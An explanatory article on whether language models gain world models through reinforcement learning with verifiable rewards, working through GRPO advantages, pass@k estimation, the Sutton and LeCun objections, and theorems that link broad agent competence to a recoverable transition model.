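# Whether language models can acquire a world model through agentic and reasoning training with verifiable rewards

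## World models and training with verifiable rewards

In artificial intelligence, a world model is whatever lets a system predict how its environment will change after a given action. A chess program's world model is the rules of chess, which determine the position after each move. A language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, is first trained to predict text and is not given such rules. Since about 2024, developers have also trained these models on tasks whose results a program can check, such as doing a sum with a known answer, writing a proof that a proof checker accepts, or fixing a bug so that the tests pass. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it has helped produce coding agents, which are language models that read and edit files and run commands over many steps to finish a software task.

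Coding agents now match skilled people on some work, but it is less clear what they learned in training. They may have acquired a model of how software responds to their actions, or they may only have become better at choosing among actions they could already take. These possibilities are easy to confuse, partly because "world model" has more than one meaning and partly because a passing test is weak evidence of how the agent passed it.

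### Two senses of the term

The idea of a world model comes from psychology. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) suggested that an animal or a person thinks using a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions, which lets it test alternatives before choosing one. By a model, Craik meant any physical system whose parts relate to one another much as the parts of the imitated process do. Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, is a model in this sense because it combines oscillations the way the tide does, even though it looks nothing like the sea. Similarly, an engineer with a good model can work out whether a bridge will bear a train before building it.

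The mathematics of world models comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. In the strict sense, a world model is a transition model, P(s'|s,a), which gives the probability of each next state s' after an agent takes action a in state s of the environment. The usual formal definition, set out in *OpenWorldLib* (2026), adds an observation model (what the agent will see in a given state) and a reward model.

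A state representation is an internal encoding of how things are now. It is weaker than a world model because it need not predict what comes next. Similarly, a photograph of a chess position shows where every piece stands but not how the pieces can move.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built a state representation and a transition model as separate parts of a system that learned to drive a simulated car from images. The first part, V, compresses the current frame into 32 numbers, which represent the state. The second, M, is the transition model. It takes those numbers, the action and its own memory of earlier frames, and outputs a probability distribution over the next frame's 32 numbers. A small controller with 867 parameters picks the steering, acceleration and braking. V and M learned without rewards from 10,000 drives with random actions. With V alone, the controller averaged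 632 points, and the car wobbled and missed the sharper corners. A somewhat larger controller, still without M, reached 788. With access to M's internal state, the original small controller reached 906, above the 900 needed to solve the task. Since M's internal state also summarises earlier frames, part of that gain may come from memory rather than prediction. The controller also never ran M forward to compare imagined futures.

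The term has since come to be used much more broadly. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026) observes that computer-vision researchers often apply the term to video generators and judge them by how their frames look, while reinforcement-learning researchers ask whether the model improves an agent's decisions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses a definition that includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. Under that definition, a paper that finds the transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) and a paper that finds an encoding of the current position can both report a world model.

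For a code repository, the state is everything that could affect what happens next, including the text of the files, the installed packages, the running processes and the system settings. An action is an edit or a shell command, and the transition is the change that follows, such as a new line in a file, a missing directory or a crashed server. The agent sees only part of the state. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann et al., 2026) describes terminal output as a lossy projection of the state that shows error messages and exit codes but not the full file system or every running process. In a practical test, the agent therefore predicts the next observation, which is the text that will come back, rather than the full next state s'. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) defines a "text world model" similarly, as a function from a state and a candidate action to a textual rendering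 of the resulting state. Most commands do the same thing each time they run from the same state, so P(s'|s,a) usually puts nearly all its weight on a single outcome, but the agent may still be unable to predict that outcome because it does not know all of s.

An agent also needs a policy, a rule for choosing its next action based on what it has observed. A policy can work without predicting the results of its actions. Li and colleagues note that a coding agent may patch a file without simulating what the change will do when the program runs. Zhu thinks effective action still often requires the policy to capture some of the environment's dynamics. A world model that arises this way, as a by-product of other training, is implicit. An explicit world model comes from training the system to predict consequences or from writing the dynamics as a program.

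### From pretraining to verifiable rewards

Developers train a modern language model in stages, and any of them might leave some knowledge of consequences behind.

Pretraining comes first and costs the most. The model reads an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet, and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training lowers −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Although nobody designed this objective to teach dynamics, the text is full of actions and their results, as Zhu points out. For example, a terminal session pasted into a forum might show a command followed by its error message, which gives the model a little evidence about P(s'|s,a). Critics such as Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun deny that such examples add up to a world model. Zhu similarly cautions that a model can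 produce plausible sequences and still predict badly what an unfamiliar action will do.

Mid-training continues next-token prediction on selected data. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports an early trial. A model of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens of code and then 150 billion of mathematics scored 21.9% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A comparison model trained on general text instead of the code scored 19.1%. The selected data can also be execution traces, which are step-by-step records of which lines of a program ran and what values its variables held. Li and colleagues give the example of Code World Model, a language model trained on traces of Python programs. Such a model is explicitly trained in prediction before it receives any reward.

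In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers or whole trajectories, which record an attempt's observations, reasoning, actions and outcome. SFT uses the same formula as pretraining but different data. Shrivastava and colleagues began some of their experiments from a model that had imitated about 15,000 terminal sessions by a stronger one. Because a demonstration records what one capable agent did, it rarely shows what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

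Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts at a task instead of on demonstrations. A program called the verifier scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the attempts that pass. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a question paired with a verifier that maps any proposed solution to 0 or 1. The method is appealing largely because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. For example, a completed Sudoku grid is quick to check even if it took a long time to solve. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training in his review of the year 2025, excerpted in Willison (2025).

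When a model answers a mathematics question and the episode ends, the environment has no further state to predict. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls such single-turn training a degenerate case of the usual decision process. An agentic task runs over many steps, each with its own transition, and the model sees only part of the state at each step, so learning to predict those transitions could help it.

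The base model, meaning the model before the training stage under study, may already predict a good deal about programs. So if an agent has a world model after RLVR, RLVR did not necessarily produce it.

### A bug fix, from failing test to reward

In a simple example, a function should return how many pages a list of items will fill, but it has a bug that rounds the result down. For ten items at three to a page, it returns 3 instead of 4. The repository has a failing test that checks for 4 pages with ten items and a passing test that checks for 3 pages with nine items.

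An agent starts with a bug report and a shell. It runs the failing test and reads the error, `expected 4, got 3`. It opens the file, finds the division and adds 1 to the result. The failing test now passes, but the change has broken another test, because nine items now produce 4 pages instead of 3. The agent sees this new failure only if it runs the whole suite. If it does, it replaces the added 1 with a formula that rounds up, `(items + per_page - 1) // per_page`, checks that both tests pass and declares the task finished. The verifier then runs the suite and returns 1. Shrivastava and colleagues train terminal agents in much this way. Each agent has up to 16 turns in an isolated container, and the whole trajectory receives a single reward, 1 if the final tests pass and 0 if they do not.

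A world model would have helped at the first edit, because an agent that could foresee the result for nine items would not have added the 1. But the agent could manage without foresight. The test suite runs in a second and does no damage, so the agent can edit, run the tests, read the error and edit again. Craik's case for carrying a model in the head rested on "cheapness, speed, and convenience", and in a well-tested repository, running the real experiment takes about as little time and effort as using a model of it. Coding is therefore an awkward place to look for world models, because the ready feedback that makes RLVR work there also lets an agent succeed without one.

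Predicting the result of an action is more useful when the agent can't easily or safely try it. A test suite may take six hours, a command may delete a customer database, the agent may have only a few turns left, or the verifier may use tests that the agent cannot run. Trainers can also prevent the model from running experiments on purpose. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 task generators with verifiers, many of them from programming contests, and barred the model from executing code. To sort a list, for example, the model must carry out something like the computation by reasoning alone, even though the verifier may run a sorting program.

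### How GRPO turns passes and failures into training

A common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. One round of it, for one task, goes as follows.

1. Sample a group of attempts at the same task from the current model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question and Shrivastava and colleagues used 16. The example below uses 8.
2. Check each attempt and record its reward r. *DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a second neural network that estimated quality. In RLVR a verifier's 0 or 1 takes the place of that estimate, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes the formula in this form.
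3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
5. Update the model so that every token of an attempt with positive advantage becomes likelier, and every token of an attempt with negative advantage less likely, in proportion to A.

Suppose eight attempts at the page-count bug, of which six stop after the first edit and fail. Two pass. One of the two ran the whole suite, saw the damage and repaired it. The other worked through the nine-item case in its reasoning before touching the file and rounded up at the first try. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared distances from the mean average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. (Code that divides by n − 1 when it computes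 the deviation, as a common software default does, gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of zero, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the task, however informative the error messages were. The same happens when all eight pass. This is a common problem in practice. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, all eight fail about two times in three. Zeng and colleagues discard such groups and keep sampling until they have a full batch of tasks with mixed results. Their generators also raise the difficulty as the model improves, so that fewer groups have to be discarded.

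The division in step 4 has a side effect, which shows in the advantages for other results.

| Passes out of 8 | Each pass | Each failure | Without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 and −0.13 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 and −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 and −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.13 and −0.88 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one of eight attempts succeeds, that success changes the model much more than each success does when four succeed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always passes, and reports a proposal to stop dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That change would put less weight on rare successes at hard problems, which may be the most useful examples to learn from.

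The algorithm is designed to limit how much each update changes the model. For each token, it compares the probability under the new model with the probability under the model that generated the attempt. Once that ratio has moved more than a set amount, say 20%, in the direction the advantage favors, the token stops contributing to the update for that batch. Many versions also add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Wolfe points out in *Agentic World Models* that, apart from these limits and the advantage, the formula is close to the one for supervised training. In effect, GRPO trains the model to imitate its own attempts, with a weight of +1.73 on the good ones and −0.58 on the bad.

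Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so a pointless command in a passing attempt is reinforced as much as the fix, and a correct diagnosis in a failing attempt is discouraged along with everything else. In the example, the attempt that foresaw the problem and the attempt that ran into it and recovered both receive an advantage of +1.73. The update therefore strengthens both foresight and the habit of running the whole test suite, and the reward does not favour either.

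The model reads the terminal's output as part of the trajectory, but trainers normally exclude those tokens from the update because the model did not write them. Plain GRPO therefore does not directly train the model to predict error messages or test results. Any transition model this training produces must arise indirectly. One route is through the model's reasoning text, which the update does include. If attempts that reason through the consequences of actions pass more often, the update makes such reasoning more common.

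### Counting successes with pass@k

The standard measure of success is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. With k = 1, it is ordinary accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 hand-written Python problems. An attempt counted as correct if it passed the problem's unit tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with a single attempt and 70.2% when given 100 attempts at each.

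Making exactly k attempts and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead make a larger number n of attempts, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, drawn at random from the n without replacement, all come from the failures. One minus that is the probability that the draw includes a success. The average over all problems is the reported score.

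Suppose a model solves a problem once in 64 attempts. With c = 1, the fraction simplifies to (64 − k)/64, so pass@k is k/64. That is 1.6% at k = 1, 50% at k = 32 and 100% at k = 64. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 1/64)^k, is biased; it gives only 40% at k = 32. The 100% means only that these 64 attempts included a success. If the true success rate is 1 in 64, a fresh set of 64 would contain none about 36% of the time.

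The same model thus appears unable to solve the problem at k = 1 and able to solve it at k = 64. Researchers who dispute whether RLVR adds abilities or only makes existing ones reliable therefore compare scores at small and large k. Turning a high pass@k into correct answers also requires a way to pick out the attempt that worked. When a version of Codex with further training made 100 attempts at each problem, choosing an attempt by the unit tests solved 77.5% of the problems, while choosing the one to which the model gave the highest average probability solved 44.5%.

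### Success, prediction, and success because of prediction

An agent's success is the easiest thing to establish, by running the verifier and counting passes. To test whether the agent can predict consequences, an evaluator has to ask it what the environment will return after an action, before anyone carries the action out. Neither measurement shows whether the agent succeeds *because* it can predict, since it might forecast every error message correctly and still choose its commands by habit. Both passing attempts at the page-count bug count equally as successes, though only one passed because of a prediction, and nobody could tell which from the rewards.

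Shrivastava and colleagues measured task success and prediction on the same models and found that success can improve while prediction barely changes. GRPO raised the share of held-out terminal tasks that Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, solved from 34.2% to 54.9%. The researchers then took 2,168 terminal sessions by a larger model and computed how much probability the trained model gave to the output that followed each command. On average, GRPO had barely changed this probability. An average over every token of every log and file listing could hide a gain on the few words that matter to a decision, such as whether a test passed. The flat score also doesn't show that the model lacked a world model, since it may have acquired one in pretraining and learned to use it better.

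Testing the causal claim requires changing the agent's ability to predict, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether success changes. Ha and Schmidhuber came close when they ran their controller with and without M, their transition model, which they could disconnect because it was a separate component. In a language model, any knowledge of the consequences of actions shares its weights with the policy, so there is no separate component to disconnect.

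## Arguments and theorems about whether success requires a world model

Without a decisive experiment, much of the debate about language models has relied on general arguments. Turing Award winners Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun hold that an intelligent agent needs a learned model of what its actions will do and that language models lack one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must contain a transition model, whether or not anyone meant to give it one. The critics and the theorem can both be right only if language models succeed at a narrower range of goals than they appear to.

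### Sutton's and LeCun's objections

Critics often object that a language model learns what people say rather than what happens. If most forum users write that a command is harmless when it actually empties a folder, a model trained on their posts will tend to repeat the error, because pretraining doesn't involve running the command.

Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, places more emphasis on the fact that the model stops learning. After interviewing him in 2025, Dwarkesh Patel stated the position as strongly as he could in *Richard Sutton*: language models cannot learn on the job, so however large they grow, the field will need a new architecture that can. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, before developers release it. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 conversation, Sutton said of today's assistants, "Their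 weights never change". He and Javed, his former student and co-founder, start from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. They argue that every agent's model of the world is therefore a rough approximation, and that the agent has to keep correcting it for whatever part of the world it is in.

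Sutton and Javed have similar doubts about simulated training data. Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake", because the little program that generates it can only describe a small world. Javed asked who would produce such data if all the engineers at the AI companies went on holiday. Both remarks apply to much of RLVR, since people write many of its tasks and verifiers. Javed does want agents to learn from simulators, but only ones that the agents build themselves and correct from experience.

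Sutton also said that the field has no example of a system that learns a model and then plans with it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, planned its moves, but the rules of Go supplied its model. In mathematics, the proof language Lean similarly determines what each step of a proof does. MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo, is a counterexample to Sutton's literal claim because it learned a model of how games unfold and planned with it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the system has discovered for itself, rather than models that only predict the next moment, which makes it easier to defend.

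In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun uses "world model" in the strict sense of a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A system with such a model can set a target state and search for actions that would reach it, even in a situation it has never met. A "pure LLM", he says, does no such search, so developers must train it for every situation it may encounter. He thinks text misled people about how far this approach could go. Because a language has a finite number of words, a network can assign a probability to each possible next word, but no network can do that for each possible next frame of a video. He proposes learning an abstract representation that leaves out the unpredictable details and predicting only what remains.

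In a lecture that April, LeCun said that almost no current agentic systems could predict the outcome of their actions, and that this might make them dangerous. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he considers language models "essentially a dead end".

LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics. In Gamble's interview *AI for the Real World*, he says language models do so well in those fields because manipulating symbols there is "kind of the substrate of reasoning". In Seoul in October 2026, he again granted that predicting the next word works for both, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). The exception covers most of what RLVR trains, so his argument counts less against coding agents than his blunter remarks suggest. It leaves open whether manipulating symbols makes prediction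 unnecessary or is a way of predicting. Software also isn't always purely symbolic. The function that counts pages is, but a payment service that fails whenever a supplier's server is slow depends on things outside the code.

LeCun and Sutton both have money at stake. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models using his approach, and Sutton founded Oak Lab with Javed to build agents that never stop learning.

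### What the verifier adds

RLVR weakens the one-line objection considerably, because the reward depends on what happened. If the command empties the folder and the tests then fail, that failure determines the reward, however many people called the command harmless.

Patel went further in a follow-up on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*. He sees no sharp line between imitation and reinforcement learning, since predicting the next token is like reinforcement learning with one-token episodes. He argues that what a model gains from imitation helps it learn from ground truth. He compares human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation. GRPO is consistent with his argument about imitation, because a model that knew no code would fail every attempt and never start to improve, whereas imitation makes it capable enough that some attempts pass.

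But the only ground truth the model learns from is one number per attempt, because the update excludes the terminal output. A model can learn from these numbers which actions tend to succeed without learning what effects they have. RLVR therefore addresses the objection that language models have no contact with reality, but whether they learn to predict it remains an open question.

### When learning stops at release

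Sutton replies that even this contact with reality ends when the developer releases the model. A deployed agent that reads "module not found" will act differently for the rest of the session because the message is now in its context, the text it takes as input. Javed accepts that context changes what a model does next, but he does not count this as learning, since the weights don't change. Unless someone saves a note, the agent starts the next session without that information.

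Some developers update models after release. Javed told Sequoia Capital that, as he understands it, the code editor company Cursor gathers data from many users and then updates the shared model in one batch. He accepts this as continual learning but considers it inefficient, because one user cannot teach the model something specific to one project. Updating on a single example at a time causes catastrophic forgetting, in which training on the new example damages what the network learned before. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". He proposes giving every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change, and continually adding new random units to the network for use in later learning.

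A model with frozen weights might still learn well from its context if training had taught it how. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* argues that imitation can't teach this. Suppose we have a record of everything a programmer did during a first year on a large codebase. The programmer makes better decisions in December than in January because their brain has changed, but the record doesn't include those changes. To imitate the December decisions, a frozen model would have to reproduce the effect of those changes by reading eleven months of logs. It could probably do this for an afternoon's learning, but for a year's it would have to run something like a complete learning algorithm in its activations, and imitating the programmer's actions is a poor way to acquire one.

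The argument is strong against pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which are forms of imitation. It is weaker against RLVR, which can reward an agent for exploring early in an attempt and later using what it found. But RLVR can only reward learning that helps before the attempt ends, and attempts in Shrivastava and colleagues' terminal training lasted at most 16 turns.

The continual-learning objection is about keeping a world model accurate, and it does not show that a frozen model lacks one. A chess program with fixed rules can predict the result of every move. Frozen weights become a problem when the environment changes, for example when a library renames a function a month after the model's release.

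### A theorem that broad competence implies a model

Richens and colleagues showed how an outsider could use an agent's behaviour alone to recover a model of its environment, starting from the agent's policy and goals. This was the remaining case after planning, which derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which derives the goal from a policy and a model.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) never change, the agent sees the current state exactly, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent receives goals instead of rewards. The simplest goal is to be in a certain state, or take a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal strings several of these together in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals is its depth,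 n. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine, which takes a series of steps, or to find an engineer and report the fault.

The failure rate δ measures the agent against the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The agent must meet this standard on every goal of depth n or less. The definition does not depend on how the agent works or how it was trained.

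For any n above 1, Richens and colleagues prove, the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others although the code has not changed. Suppose one passes half the time, so P = 0.5, and the agent has δ = 0.1. At depth 11, the error is at most √(0.5/9), or about 0.24, so the estimate is between 0.26 and 0.74. At depth 101, the error is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. Longer goals make it possible to estimate P this accurately from a much weaker agent. An agent with δ = 0.9 need only achieve a tenth of the best possible success rate, but its choices on goals of depth 901 also give an estimate within 0.075 of P.

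People sometimes cite the older good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) for the same conclusion. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that a good controller follows a deterministic policy, which could be as trivial as taking the same action in every state. Their own theorem recovers probabilities that anyone can compare with the real ones.

### How choices reveal probabilities

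The proof uses goals that work as bets. For the flaky test, such a goal might have two alternatives. The agent can create a file named A and then see the test pass at most k times in five runs, or create a file named B and then see it pass more than k times. The files only record the agent's choice. Because the agent must create one of them before running the test and cannot influence the runs, its choice shows which result it treats as more likely.

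If the test really passes half the time, the odds for each k are as follows.

| k | At most k passes | More than k passes | Choice of an agent with δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | B |
| 1 | 19% | 81% | B |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | either |
| 3 | 81% | 19% | A |
| 4 | 97% | 3% | A |

At k = 1, choosing A would succeed 19% of the time and choosing B would succeed 81% of the time. An agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve at least nine tenths of the best success rate, so it has to choose B. As k rises, the agent switches from B to A at k = 2 or k = 3. Dividing the k at which it switches by the five runs gives an estimate for P of 0.4 or 0.6. The true value is 0.5, so the error is 0.1, well within the guaranteed bound of 0.24.

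A goal with N runs has depth n = 2N + 1, because the opening action is one sub-goal and each run adds two, one for running the test in the right state and one for the result. Five runs therefore make a goal of depth 11. By Chebyshev's inequality, the switching point is within √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of the average number of passes, NP. Dividing by N and substituting (n − 1)/2 for N gives the bound in the theorem. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition model. For each transition, the agent needs to be competent only at bets like those in the table, which are a tiny fraction of all the goals of that depth.

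Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n. Good average performance may therefore be enough for the procedure to work, at least in an environment this small.

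For the many commands that have only one possible result, P is 0 or 1 and the bound is zero. An agent with δ below 1 never bets on an impossible outcome when the alternative is possible, so a single bet shows which outcome the command will produce. In the page-count example, adding 1 to the result fixed one test and broke the other. Suppose an agent that had not yet rerun either test was given the goal of either creating A and then seeing the nine-item test pass, or creating B and then seeing it fail. An agent that reliably created B in such cases would have predicted that the change would break the test.

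Rare events are harder to recover. If a command corrupts its data once in a hundred runs, the error bound at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is 0.015, which is larger than the 0.01 probability of corruption. An agent could meet the standard and still behave as if the corruption never happened. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, need only learn the more common transitions.

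### Immediate goals, random policies and hidden states

At n = 1 the formula divides by zero and guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues studied agents that pursue only goals they can achieve with their next action, to find out whether this was a weakness of the proof or a fact about short-sighted agents. Even a perfect agent of this kind has a policy that puts no limit on the transition probabilities, because the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. Given two buttons, for example, it would press the first whether they worked 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%.

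The closest thing to an immediate goal in coding is a task in which the model writes one program, submits it and receives a score. By this argument, a perfect record on such tasks would not imply that the model has a transition model, although it might have one anyway. Agentic training involves many steps, so the theorem could at least apply there.

The original theorem assumes a deterministic agent that observes the full state, but coding agents see only part of the state and usually sample their output at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though doing so has a drawback.

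An agent that can act randomly could toss a coin between A and B at every k and succeed half the time while knowing nothing about the test. Even the best policy can't succeed more than 100% of the time, so the coin-tosser's δ is at most 0.5. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 0.5 and looks for the point where the agent begins to favour A over B. For the flaky test with δ = 0.1, this limits the error to 0.12 at depth 101, compared with 0.075 for a deterministic agent. At depth 11 the limit is 0.59, while guessing 0.5 every time would keep the error to at most 0.5.

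The result for hidden states is odd, as Cifuentes acknowledges, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals set no time limit, so an agent that acts at random will eventually reach the right state and take the right action there as many times as the goal requires. It only needs to know which bet to make at the start. The goals refer to true states, so the agent can achieve one without realising it.

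If the goals refer to observations instead, the result can fail. Where everything looks the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing any transition probability. Cifuentes leaves open how much anyone could recover from an agent in less extreme cases, and adds that a penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false. Both points matter for coding agents, because their tasks usually concern something visible, such as the output of a test, and they have a limited number of turns.

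Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. Exactly two passes in five runs can occur in ten orders, and the original proof counts each order as a separate alternative. Cifuentes uses bets with only two alternatives, such as one pass against three failures in a row. If an optimal agent bets on the pass, P must be at least (1 − P)³, and so at least about 0.32. With enough bets of this kind, the error for a deterministic agent shrinks in proportion to log n/n, which is faster than in the original proof. The agent can therefore be less general than Richens and colleagues assumed, but it must still bet well on every transition to be recovered.

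### How far the theorem reaches coding agents

The theorem's δ limits an agent's failure on each goal separately, compared with the best possible policy, whereas a benchmark score is an average over the tasks that someone chose to include, so a coding agent that solves 80% of a benchmark can't be assumed to have a δ of 0.2. RLVR for coding also mostly rewards an agent for making tests pass. The theorem needs an agent that would do equally well if asked to make a test fail, or to get three passes in ten runs of a flaky test, for every state and action whose consequences are to be recovered. The experiment with 20 states gives some evidence that average competence could be enough, but a repository has far more states than anyone could list, and an agent visits very few of them.

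The environment also fits the assumptions poorly. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database, or sends an email, cannot get back to the earlier state, so not every state can be reached from every other. Package registries and outside services change from week to week, so the transition probabilities are not fixed. Richens and colleagues expect the limits on agents to be stricter in more realistic environments. They also conclude that an agent will need to do some learning during use where nobody can feasibly learn the dynamics in advance, which is close to what Sutton says. Coping with a changed environment takes more knowledge than coping with a new goal. Richens and Everitt (2024) found that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned which variables cause which. An agent that faces only new goals in a fixed environment can do without some of that knowledge. For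 example, if two settings always change together, it need not know which one causes the other to change.

If a coding agent met all the conditions, its policy would determine a transition model, but the network might not compute with one. The procedure uses only the agent's choices, so a lookup table with the right choice for every goal would yield the same probabilities as an agent that simulated each run. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They prove that the policy encodes a model but do not claim that the agent plans with it. Finding out what a network computes requires examining its internals. The theorem also does not guarantee that the agent would answer correctly if asked what a command would do.

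The bets also force the agent to commit before it has looked, which a coding agent seldom has to do. A coding agent can run the flaky test 50 times and count the passes, which gives an estimate of P with a standard error of 0.07. That is about as precise as the knowledge of P that the theorem guarantees, at depth 101, in an agent that had to know the answer beforehand. The roboticist Rodney Brooks generalised this idea in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). As Richens and colleagues summarise it, Brooks held that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can come from a loop of acting and perceiving without any internal representation of the world. They concede that the success of agents trained without explicit models has largely supported his view, although they suspect that many such agents have learned implicit ones.

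The theorem does not refute Brooks when the agent can look before it chooses. An agent that can experiment first can do well at every bet by following a fixed routine of running the test, counting the results and then choosing. This requires it to know how to find out what will happen, which takes much less knowledge than predicting it. In a repository with a fast and thorough test suite, the real program is also a more accurate model of itself than anything a network could store.

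Brooks's position is less convincing as an account of how an agent chooses what to try. A repository of 10,000 lines allows an enormous number of possible edits, and an agent with 16 turns can test only a few, so it needs some way to pick promising ones. It could predict what each edit would do, or it could have learned to associate certain error messages with certain fixes, which involves no prediction. Its success within the turn limit doesn't show which method it used.

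A task that required an agent to commit to a prediction before acting would distinguish agents that have a world model from those that don't. Richens and colleagues suggest finding small sets of simple tasks that an agent could master only by learning a world model, and then training agents on them. For a coding agent, such a task might require it to predict a command's output before it could use the shell, with its reward depending on whether the prediction was correct.

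## Whether reward training adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

Rewarding an agent for correct predictions can give it a new world model only if RLVR can teach a model to do things it could not do before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that so far it mostly has not done so. They compared open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

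### Why the crossover suggests reweighting

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. Training raises the rate to 60% on eight of them and lowers it to zero on the other two. Accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5% to 48%. But with 32 attempts at each problem, the base model solves about 8.1 of the ten on average, while the trained model can never solve more than eight. With 128 attempts, the base model solves practically all ten. In this example, training only changed how often the model produced solutions that the base model could already write, which researchers call reweighting.

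Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained models' reasoning was under the base models, and concluded that the base models could already have produced it. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems the model could solve, so the networks were capable of learning more. GRPO explains part of the difference, because it has to start from correct solutions that the model already produces occasionally.

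Whether a model can "already" solve a problem depends on how many attempts it gets, however. A language model gives some probability to every sequence of tokens, so with enough attempts it would write any proof by accident. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which they consider a practical number. That many attempts is practical for a researcher who can check them against an answer key. But a coding agent that finds the correct fix once in 1,000 attempts is useless unless something can pick that fix out. Training that made it find the fix in half its attempts would make the agent far more useful, even if the training counted as reweighting.

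### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model with hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem may get the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues took the school word problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts and read the reasoning behind every correct answer. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, a competition with much harder problems, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model (leaving out one unclear case) and 4 of 6 for the trained model.

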